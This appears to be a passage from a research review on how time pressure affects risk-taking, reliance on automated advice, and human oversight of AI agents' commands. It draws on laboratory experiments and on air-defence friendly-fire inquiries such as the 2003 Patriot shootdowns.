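People in a hurry make more mistakes, and random mistakes can look like a change in risk tolerance. Suppose someone with plenty of time picks the riskier of two gambles 36% of the time. When hurried, she makes two out of every seven choices at random. Half of those random choices go to the riskier gamble, so her overall rate rises to 40%, although she likes risk no more than before. Someone who started at 64% would fall to 60% for the same reason.

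In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) found that the share of risky choices rose from 36% to 40% when 43 people had two seconds per choice instead of thirty. In a second experiment, 60 students had time limits based on their own practice times, and the share rose from 34% to 38%. The researchers then fitted a model that measures a person's taste for risk separately from how consistently they act on it. Under time pressure, consistency fell in both experiments, while the taste for risk showed no clear change.

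The second experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was clearly worse, regardless of how much risk a person was willing to take. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, people chose it 3.3% of the time without time pressure and 9.7% of the time with it. When the worse gamble was the safer one, the rate rose from 16.8% to 22.5%. A greater willingness to take risks could explain the first increase but not the second.

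However, random error can't easily explain every result. It pulls choices towards an even split, but time pressure moved the students in Amsterdam past that point, from choosing the certain loss 47% of the time to 60%. Kirchler and colleagues also estimated random error separately and found more of it under time pressure, but the difference in how people treated losses remained.

The same problem affects records of oversight. A reviewer who normally stops 80% of harmful commands and 10% of harmless ones will stop about 71% and 21% respectively if she answers at random in two cases out of seven. When most commands are harmless, she will stop more commands in total and look more cautious, even though she lets more harmful ones through.

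### People who miss the deadline

Experimenters often leave out people who answer too late, which skews the results if slow people choose differently from fast ones. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, had 379 people make one set of 24 choices with ample time and another with a tight time budget. Under the tight budget, 90 people failed to finish. With ample time, these 90 had taken almost 50% longer than the rest and made better choices, with an expected loss of €1.06 per choice instead of €1.21.

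Excluding people who don't finish in time can make hurry seem to affect choices when it doesn't. Half of the choices offered a gamble that was worse on average but included a chance to win something. The people who finished under the tight time budget took this gamble 60.8% of the time, and they had taken it 60.7% of the time when they had ample time, so hurry hardly affected them. But the whole group took it only 57.4% of the time with ample time, so comparing that figure with the finishers' 60.8% would wrongly suggest that hurry made the gamble more tempting.

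This is probably a minor problem in the experiments on losses above. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann lost only four to eight people per measure under the four-second limit, and Kirchler's hurried participants gave no answer in 2.5% to 6.2% of cases.

In real oversight, the system's default takes effect when a reviewer answers too late, and that outcome stays in the record. If the default is to proceed unless the reviewer vetoes, careful reviewers who need more time would let more actions through. They would look like people who accept more risk unless the log distinguishes a missing response from an approval.

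### Defaults and short decision times

White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, tested whether a short decision time makes people more likely to end up with the default. Participants earned an extra ten cents and could give it to a charity. For some, the money went to charity unless they chose to keep it, while others kept it unless they chose to give. The researchers pooled their experiments, in most of which the short limit was two seconds:

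| Time to decide | Donated when giving was the default | Donated when keeping was the default |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 78% | 33% |
| Longer | 61% | 51% |

The default made a difference of 45 percentage points when time was short, but only 10 when it was longer. Two earlier studies by other researchers found that time made no difference, but even their quick participants took about 20 seconds in one study and more than four minutes in the other.

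Many hurried people may have ended up with the default because they ran out of time, not because they preferred it. In one of the experiments, they took 2.0 seconds on average under a two-second limit. If 40% of people were too slow and the rest chose as they would have with longer to decide, donation rates would be about 77% and 31%, very close to the actual figures. White and colleagues point out that hurried participants did not report feeling less able to decide. Still, the default had a stronger effect on people who did not know about the limit, as we would expect if the page moved on before they had answered.

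People who run out of time can also appear cautious. In *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?*, participants inflated a virtual balloon that could burst with any pump. Those with three seconds per decision averaged 5.7 pumps on the balloons that didn't burst, compared with 7.9 for those without a limit. A missed deadline ended the trial, so slowness may explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the averages were almost equal, at 5.5 and 5.6, among participants who had been prompted to think about regret.

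People can also form their own defaults. Couto and colleagues gave some participants gambles that usually made the safer option attractive, and gave others gambles that favoured the riskier one. Over 324 choices, each group increasingly chose the type it already chose most often, whether or not participants were hurried. This resembles the drift in the face-matching experiments, and a reviewer who usually presses "allow" may likewise become more likely to press it as the session goes on.

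### From gambles to harm to others

These experiments give little reason to assume that a time limit alone makes people accept more harm. They are more useful for showing how other effects can be mistaken for a change in risk tolerance than for predicting what an overseer will do.

These results may not apply to overseers, partly because the participants risked little, and only for themselves. Kirchler's participants could lose no more than the money they had received for turning up, and White's had about ten cents at stake in their decisions. An overseer may delete a stranger's records or endanger an aircraft's crew. She may take more care because the harm is serious, or less because it falls on someone else, and we can't learn which from experiments where people gamble small sums of their own money.

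Some experiments do involve another person. *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, by Chen and Krajbich, measured how much information people looked up before deciding how to divide money with someone else. Under high time pressure, they looked up 1.4 items on average, compared with 2.2 under low pressure, and they were less likely to see both of the available facts. An overseer who skips the information about who might be harmed could seem indifferent to those people even if she cares about them.

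The odds are different too. Kirchler's gambles all had a 50% chance of a loss, and participants knew it. A reviewer may face a one-in-200 chance of a loss without being told the odds, so an error in her estimate could easily matter more than a small change in her risk tolerance.

An overseer's choices also depend on what she regards as a loss. If she sees a blocked command as lost work, allowing it is a gamble to avoid a certain loss, but if she sees a finished task as a gain, blocking the command gives up a likely gain to stay safe. In most of these experiments, hurry affected choices about gains and losses differently, so the same time limit might make her stricter or more lenient depending on how her employer describes the job.

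Finally, most of the participants were students whom the researchers randomly assigned to hurry, whereas air-defence operators and traders have chosen fast work and trained for it. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues warn that people who choose such work may cope with time pressure better than the average participant. In their data, people who scored higher on reasoning tests and were more confident in their abilities were less likely to miss the deadline, though much of the variation remained unexplained. The person who reviews an AI agent's commands, however, is often its user, whom nobody has selected for working quickly.

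## Experiments on people checking automated advice against the clock

Unlike participants in the gambling experiments, a person reviewing an AI agent's commands often has automated advice. For example, a check might label the deletion of "old_backup" safe before she decides. If she follows the label more often when rushed, she may have become more tolerant of risk, or she may have realised that the check is more reliable than she is when she has little time.

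Researchers have mostly studied how people check automated advice under time pressure using simpler machines than today's AI agents. A typical aid marks an X-ray image of a suitcase as dangerous or harmless, and a person makes the final decision. The experimenters usually choose in advance when the aid will be wrong, so we learn more about how people use advice in a hurry than about the mistakes current models make.

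### Searching luggage for weapons

Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of a bag. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and others had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, people saw the aid's verdict before inspecting the image, and the shorter time worsened performance with or without an aid. In the second, they saw the verdict after inspecting the image, and the shorter time worsened performance only for those who worked alone. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

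Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, describe a similar result for searching medical X-rays. A highly reliable aid offset the harm of time pressure. Hurried people who had the aid searched less of the image and still did worse than the aid alone.

These overall results don't separate sensitivity from threshold, but Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured both in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. Their 45 novices used a mouse to move a small window across each image, which let the researchers record how much of the bag each novice searched. Half the bags contained a gun or a knife. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other five.

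Both measures moved. The detection rates below follow from the averages that Rieger and colleagues report, and the thresholds are approximate values worked out from those rates:

| | Ten seconds | Five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons reported | 94% | 85% |
| Harmless bags reported as dangerous | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Sensitivity | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Threshold (likelihood ratio) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Hurried people missed more than twice as many weapons as people who had ten seconds, and raised a few more false alarms. If their evidence followed the usual normal distributions, they called a bag dangerous only when the chance of a weapon reached about one in two, compared with one in three for the ten-second group. At first sight, they were more willing to let a dangerous bag through.

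However, unanswered trials may account for much of this change. Rieger and colleagues told participants that failing to answer in time would count as "no threat", which works like a veto default. One hurried participant never pressed the "no threat" key and let the time run out instead. If time ran out on just 7% of the hurried group's bags, equally often with and without a weapon, the threshold in the answers they did give would match the unhurried group's, but their sensitivity would still be lower, at about 2.2.

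A higher threshold also made sense in this task. Half the bags contained a weapon and participants received feedback on their percentage of correct answers, so the best threshold was a likelihood ratio of 1, and the hurried group came closer to it. At a real airport, a missed weapon is much worse than a needless search, but weapons are also much rarer, so the best threshold could be far from 1.

Participants had an aid for half of the bags. It caught 29 of every 30 weapons but flagged 8 of every 30 harmless bags, so it was right 85% of the time. People were right 86.3% of the time with it and 88.3% without it. The aid made them more willing to report a weapon, but they did not rely on it measurably more when they had less time. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments that found such an effect used much tighter time limits.

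Time pressure also changed which weapons people missed. The experimenters put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, people found weapons equally well in all quarters, but with five seconds their detection rate was 4.8 percentage points higher in that quarter than in the others. A hurried reviewer of an AI agent might likewise catch the kind of dangerous command she has seen before and miss an unfamiliar one.

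### Advice before or after the person's own answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by working through sets of logical rules. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, one that worked less well for 20%, and a wrong one for 20%. An inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI alone would have averaged 0.70 points per alien.

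One group saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle. A second had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third got advice before answering, after answering or not at all, at random for each puzzle, and a fourth never got any. Two on-screen timers added time pressure, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. People could exceed the 60 seconds without penalty.

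In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without the timers. Once they had worked with the timers, they stayed quick even after the timers disappeared. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, each of whom worked for 20 minutes either with the timers or without them. Over-reliance in the table is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people went along with:

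| Advice from the AI | Score, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer | Over-reliance, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Before the person answers | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person answers | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Without a timer, people who answered before seeing the advice took hardly any longer than those who saw it first. With a timer, they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and scored about the same. But people who saw the advice first were clearly more likely to accept bad recommendations with a timer than without one.

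Some people over-relied on the AI much more than others, and those who did so in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify them. Under time pressure, the less reliant half of participants outscored both the AI and people working alone, while the more reliant half did no better than the AI. In the mixed group, however, the more reliant half scored 70% on hard puzzles when they had to answer before seeing the advice, compared with 55% when the advice came first.

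Swaroop and colleagues do not report sensitivity or a threshold, which would be hard to define for a choice among several medicines. They also do not report separately how often people accepted the AI's best recommendations. Under time pressure, over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points on the 40% of puzzles where the advice was flawed, which amounts to about 7% of all puzzles. The score fell by only three points, so hurried people probably either made better use of the good advice or accepted bad advice mostly on puzzles they would have got wrong anyway. On their own, they scored only 0.51, compared with the AI's 0.70.

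Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on automated advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw the AI's advice, and could then reconsider. Giving people less time before the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because they had little chance to change their first answer. An overseer who has already decided to block a command may therefore be less likely to reverse that decision on an AI's advice when time is short.

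### When relying on the machine is the right response

People who know that their judgement gets worse in a hurry have good reason to agree with a reliable aid more often when rushed. Testing whether they do so sensibly requires comparing cases where the aid was right with cases where it was wrong. Several experiments show that advice can help or harm. In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), people doing an air traffic control task were more accurate with an aid than without one when its advice was correct, and made more errors when it was incorrect.

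Hua and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. People answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system would be right on 92.3% of the pairs.

| Viewing time | Right before seeing the verdict | Right after seeing it | Pairs on which people changed their answer |
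|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 63% | 78% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 66% | 79% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 68% | 80% | 14.8% |

Hua and colleagues conclude from the last column that time pressure increased reliance on the system. They add that hurried people had more reason to change their minds, because more of their first answers were wrong. That seems to explain most of the increase on pairs where the system was right. We estimate from the published totals that people switched to the system's verdict about half the time when it correctly disagreed with them, whether they had seen the faces for two seconds or ten.

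The system's errors reduced the number of correct answers by 31% when people had ten seconds, 45% when they had five, and 44% when they had two. This could reflect a reliance on the system that would make people useless as overseers. But the system made only two errors per person at each speed, so the differences between speeds could easily be due to chance. Hua and colleagues also report a standard measure of sensitivity, which fell as viewing times got shorter, but no measure of the threshold.

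Overall, people relied on the system too little. When it disagreed with them, it was right about nine times in ten. If they had always agreed with it, they would have got 24 of the 26 pairs right at each speed, instead of 20 or 21. This fits *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), which found that people moved their threshold in the direction of the aid's verdict, but not far enough.

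Always agreeing is the best policy only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose the system says two faces match and a border officer thinks they don't. With a one-in-ten chance of being right, she should still stop the traveller if admitting an impostor is more than nine times as bad as delaying an honest person. If the system says the faces don't match and she thinks they do, she has even more reason to stop him. So an overseer who guards against serious harm should believe warnings more readily than reassurances. If an experiment reports only how often people agreed with the machine, we can't tell whether hurry made them worse at this.

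An experiment by Tatasciore and Loft has the same problem, but its task is closer to approving a machine's actions. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants accepted or rejected automated plans for sending unmanned vehicles on missions, and that they caught fewer of the machine's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. To tell whether they became worse at spotting errors or needed stronger evidence before rejecting a plan, we would also need to know how many good plans they rejected under each time limit.

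Experts also lean more on advice under time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. Each time, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the countdown raised the weight on the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight on the expert's own earlier figure from 0.57 to 0.50.

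This probably helped them on average. The countdown increased their typical error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with the AI. The AI sometimes led experts from the correct side of 25%, a cut-off that matters for genetic testing, to the wrong side. This happened on 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, but the average error in these cases was 28 points with it and 19 without it. So few cases are weak evidence, but a hurried expert may gain from the AI on most images and still make a larger mistake than an unhurried one when it misleads her.

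### Time to think with a language model

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied the use of GPT-4o, a language model that is now old. In their experiment, 393 people played city councillors and each wrote an essay on whether to accept an offer from a company that had polluted the water supply. They had seven documents of varying quality and either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use the chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all.

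With ten minutes to write an essay, people who had the chatbot from the start did better. Those who had it only for the first third of the time averaged 3.8 points, compared with 2.75 for those who never had it. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to do better. The extra time helped them a good deal but did little for people who had started with the chatbot, who also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

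Zhi and colleagues studied essay grading, so their results don't provide a measure of sensitivity or a threshold for stopping an action. The results suggest that giving reviewers more time may not make them check more closely if they start from the machine's account of what it is doing.

Making people wait at the right moment may help more. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds between seeing its recommendation and making their final decision. They over-relied on it less and made more accurate decisions. When trust was low, delaying the recommendation for ten seconds with a message that the AI was thinking did not help. As in the gambling experiments, an enforced wait is different from having more time, so this result doesn't show that hurry caused the over-reliance.

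### Rare harms, long shifts and real responsibility

The problems participants had to catch were common in most of these experiments. Half the suitcases contained a weapon, half the pairs of faces showed two different people, and the AI's advice on the alien puzzles was flawed 40% of the time. Someone reviewing an AI agent's commands may see hundreds of harmless ones before a dangerous one, so they have fewer chances to discover that the automated check can be wrong.

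Rare errors are also hard to study. Telling a 44% rate of giving in to wrong advice from a 31% rate requires, at each speed, roughly 210 cases in which the person was right and the aid was wrong. Hua and colleagues had about half that many, even though their system erred on one pair in thirteen. If the aid erred on one case in a thousand, the same test would require hundreds of thousands of decisions unless the experimenter planted extra errors, which would make the task less realistic.

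The sessions were also short. The luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues lasted about an hour, and the face-matching one took 22 minutes on average. In the face-matching work by Fysh and Bindemann, the number of pairs already done moved the threshold most consistently, and an experiment of this length may end before such a drift becomes serious. The puzzle solvers who stayed quick after the timers disappeared suggest that a busy hour may also change how an overseer works in the quiet hour that follows, which a short experiment could miss.

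No one was waiting in a queue during these experiments, so overruling the aid delayed only the participant, and by a few seconds at most. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in a pathology laboratory comes from the number of cases, and that a fixed countdown may not produce the same behaviour.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer to decide when the stakes were higher, yet they tended to follow a machine's wrong advice more. This gives some reason to doubt that higher stakes make people more careful with such advice. In general, people who took longer followed both right and wrong advice less often. But participants chose how long to take, so difficult questions could have caused both the longer deliberation and the disagreement with the advice.

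Salatino and colleagues came closest to testing how much harm people accept. They asked 36 Belgian military cadets and officers to play drone operators, with either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack and with or without AI advice. In the hardest scenarios, an attack endangered civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants attacked in 60% of these scenarios. The researchers reported no effect of time pressure on the attack rate, although they could have missed a modest effect with so few participants.

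Participants did feel slightly less responsible when they had less time and when they had the AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with 4 seconds, and from 75 without the AI to 69 with it. Nobody was in any danger in the experiment. A real operator knows that an inquiry may follow, which could make her refuse an attack she would have approved in the laboratory, or approve one because the machine recommended it.

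## Accident investigations in air defence

Air-defence crews in war have faced decisions similar to those in the experiments described so far, but with lives at stake. When crews shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators spent months working out why. The best documented cases come from the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, when US Army Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen in under two weeks.

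A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches the symbols that the system's computers assign to whatever the radar tracks.

### The Patriot incidents of March and April 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded IFF ("identification friend or foe") request and got no reply. The crew fired, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

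The crew believed they were the target. If the symbol was right and they waited, the missile could hit the radar they were operating. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence without asking anyone, and their only link to headquarters was a relayed radio connection, so in practice only they could have stopped the launch.

It is less clear whether the system needed approval to fire or would fire by default. In the ministry's account, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that the system was waiting for their approval. That would fit Kahn and colleagues' statement that a person confirmed the target in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents. However, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led an Army study of the shootdowns, traces both to the Army's decision to run Patriot in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it (*Patriot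 Wars*, 2017).

Sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British board of inquiry put it at about a minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. One figure may run from the first detection and the other from a later step, but neither source explains its figure. The difference matters because the board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

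The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. A second, unencrypted identification code might have saved it, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications gear was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to get. Without that gear, the battery's crew also lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

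A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, former Pentagon testing chief Philip Coyle suggested that the pilot knew a missile radar was tracking him but may not have known it belonged to a Patriot battery. Like the crew in Kuwait, he had reason to think he could be killed if he waited.

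StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, no one was at the controls to oversee it. This is weak evidence, however, because it comes from a news site, not an investigation.

Hawley explains that after the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently to get a "second look" before anything fired. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready, which in effect changed the default from veto to approval.

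This arrangement failed on 2 April, when Patriot displays showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the batteries under him the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes he only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where it searched and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

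The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version of the shootdown, based on a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported a missile and the command post agreed. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected it and concluded it was heading for them and the unit they were protecting. These reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

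In Central Command's version, people decided to fire because they thought a missile was about to hit American troops. In Hawley's, the tactical director had not yet decided, and the system fired because of a default setting that he had forgotten or never known about. Either way, he could have prevented the launch by leaving the launchers on standby, and he had a brief chance to abort the interceptors in flight. Neither account includes the length of the decision window.

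### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

By Hawley's count, US Patriot units fired on eleven targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Ding (2024) counts twelve engagements and three friendly-fire incidents in *Machine Failing* because he includes the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft fired, not the Patriot unit.

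In the eleven engagements, the system classified ten targets as ballistic missiles, nine of them correctly, and one as an anti-radiation missile, incorrectly. A crew could reasonably have trusted its ballistic missile warnings much more than its anti-radiation missile warnings, but the Army had taught its crews to trust the system in general.

The formula for the best threshold shows how much this trust mattered. Suppose 2 out of every 11 targets the system wants to fire on are friendly, and shooting down a friendly jet is as bad as letting a missile through. The crew should then hold fire if what they see is more than 4.5 times as likely when the target is a friendly aircraft as when it is a missile. If they believe only one target in 10,000 is friendly, that threshold rises to almost 10,000. Crews who thought the system never targeted friendly aircraft would have had no reason to hold fire,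 however much they valued the lives of friendly pilots.

Patriot's users seem to have believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley writes that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but that this information did not reach training and the Army let users keep that belief.

The 18% figure is a poor guide to the risk Patriot posed to each friendly flight. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. Each unit could detect many flights, so Patriot units had possibly millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth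 probably successful.

### What the inquiries suggest about risk tolerance

Little evidence suggests that either crew knowingly accepted a greater risk to friendly aircraft. Neither the British board nor Central Command describes anyone who suspected that the target was friendly and fired anyway. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence and that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

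The crew that fired on the Tornado may still have made a trade-off without putting it into words. If they really had a minute, they could have waited longer for better evidence, at some risk to themselves. Firing early instead put any friendly pilot in the area at greater risk. We can't predict which way haste would shift such a choice, because experiments on gambling with losses have given inconsistent results. The crew had also been trained to "engage early", so we can't tell whether the choice reflected that training or their own risk tolerance.

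The evidence that crews lacked the information they needed is much stronger. The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not share their data well. An aircraft's failure to reply to an IFF request is weak evidence that it is an enemy if friendly equipment often fails. In a hypothetical case where enemy aircraft never reply and friendly aircraft fail to reply 1% of the time, silence is 100 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If friendly aircraft fail to reply half the time, silence is only twice as likely from an enemy. A crew that still assumes the 1% rate will then overestimate the odds that a silent aircraft is an enemy by a factor of 50.

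Time pressure only partly explains why the crew did not recognise the Tornado as friendly. Even if they had had an hour to decide, the aircraft's transponder would still have been broken and the unencrypted codes would still have been missing. But with more time, they would have seen the aircraft's path change and could perhaps have asked someone else about it.

The operators in the F/A-18 case faced a harder problem because their evidence was wrong rather than missing. Two batteries appeared to confirm each other's sighting. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the missile expert Theodore Postol suggested that batteries close together had picked up each other's radar signals and produced false targets. If that is right, the second sighting probably came from the same fault as the first and should have added little confidence. People at the command post had no quick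 way to know that.

A tolerance that other people had set in advance also contributed a good deal to both shootdowns. The Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began to descend. Those criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available around the world. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

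Hawley learned from an engineer that the contractor had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles. In a nuclear war, Hawley writes, "risk tolerance is very high". Safeguard also operated at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to mistake for a target. Patriot worked in crowded airspace, where its software was much more likely to misidentify what it tracked.

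Expectations about speed shaped this tolerance for risk. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that in both wars against Iraq, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode with a person monitoring, because such engagements leave very little time. The Defense Science Board noted that a largely automatic protocol would suit heavy missile attacks. But in 2003, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid 41,000 friendly flights, so the crews worked under rules meant for a faster tempo than they faced. Speed can't explain everything about the rules, though. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because the programmers were trying to cover many types of missile.

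Events after the loss of the F/A-18 give some further support to the idea that the risk tolerance lay in the rules. The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in the campaign. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets Patriot was defending, so the stricter rule was never tested against one. Trading firms face a similar choice when they set limits before the market opens.

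### Better crews or better software

Hawley blames a chain of decisions that began long before the war. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to people without checking whether people could handle it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, its users became complacent. Army culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Commanders tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and training consisted mainly of drills. He argues that when the crews faced a real decision, they did what the Army had taught them to do.

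*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) distinguishes real human control from going along with the machine. By its definition, a person has positive control only if they decide whether to shoot or hold fire through conscious problem solving.

Michael Vane, the general who asked for Hawley's study, described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Most experiments instead use a steady stream of decisions. Few decisions reach the crew, so they can hardly tire of approving them, but they also get little practice. When a decision does come, they have little time to work out both what has been happening and what to do about it.

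Ding puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. Contractors usually develop it in a fixed sequence, from requirements to design to testing, and operators can comment only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the problem or added it to the training. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, since they would still have had very little time and information to overrule the system.

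Others also saw a technical failure. Postol thought something was wrong with how the interceptors homed in on their targets, because two of them had changed course considerably to reach the jets. Coyle believed the main weakness was the software. When MIT Technology Review asked Raytheon, the manufacturer, a company spokesman pointed to the Defense Science Board's findings on identification and situational awareness, two problems that went beyond Patriot.

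Hawley and Ding criticise military purchasing in much the same way, so they mainly disagree about how much a better crew could have achieved. For the Tornado, that depends on how long the crew had to decide, which is disputed. If they had a minute, a crew that knew about the false alarms could have held fire and probably seen the classification change, but if they had less than ten seconds, Ding's doubts seem justified. For the F/A-18, training might have taught the tactical director what "ready" would do, but a bad design let an order to prepare become an order to fire.

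The Army later changed that design. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley explains that Patriot now has a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement without putting the launchers on standby. Even this simple change required more training. In a 2006 test of new software and a new command arrangement, Hawley observed that mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still all too frequent.

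### Correct decisions that leave no trace

Inquiries begin after someone shoots down the wrong aircraft, so we know very little about the times when crews rightly held fire. Suppose that Patriot had targeted 200 friendly aircraft in 2003 and crews had stopped it 198 times. They would have been excellent overseers. If it had targeted only two and they had stopped neither engagement, their presence would have achieved nothing. An inquiry would find the same two shootdowns in either case. There were reports of close calls in the 1991 war, but Hawley describes them as anecdotal.

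Without those cases, we can't measure the crews' sensitivity or their threshold. We also can't tell how speed affected either, because that would require comparing many tracks that left crews a minute to decide with many that left only ten seconds. Operational tests could provide such data, since the testers know which targets are friendly, but Hawley's description of the 2006 test gives no counts.

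Investigators also know the outcome, which makes some clues seem more obvious than they were. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this a clear example of hindsight bias. Central Command's spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

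Hawley's explanation is harder to dismiss as hindsight because he had argued in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble with Patriot's automatic mode. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in 2003. This is Hawley's own account, however, and he admits that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of errors people will make than how many or when.

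### USS Vincennes and the Navy's approach

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Ding reports that four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, which is longer than either figure for the Tornado.

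Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. An officer who believed that report would have had good reason to fire even if he was very reluctant to endanger civilians. The incident is therefore better evidence that people misread the information they were shown than that their risk tolerance changed.

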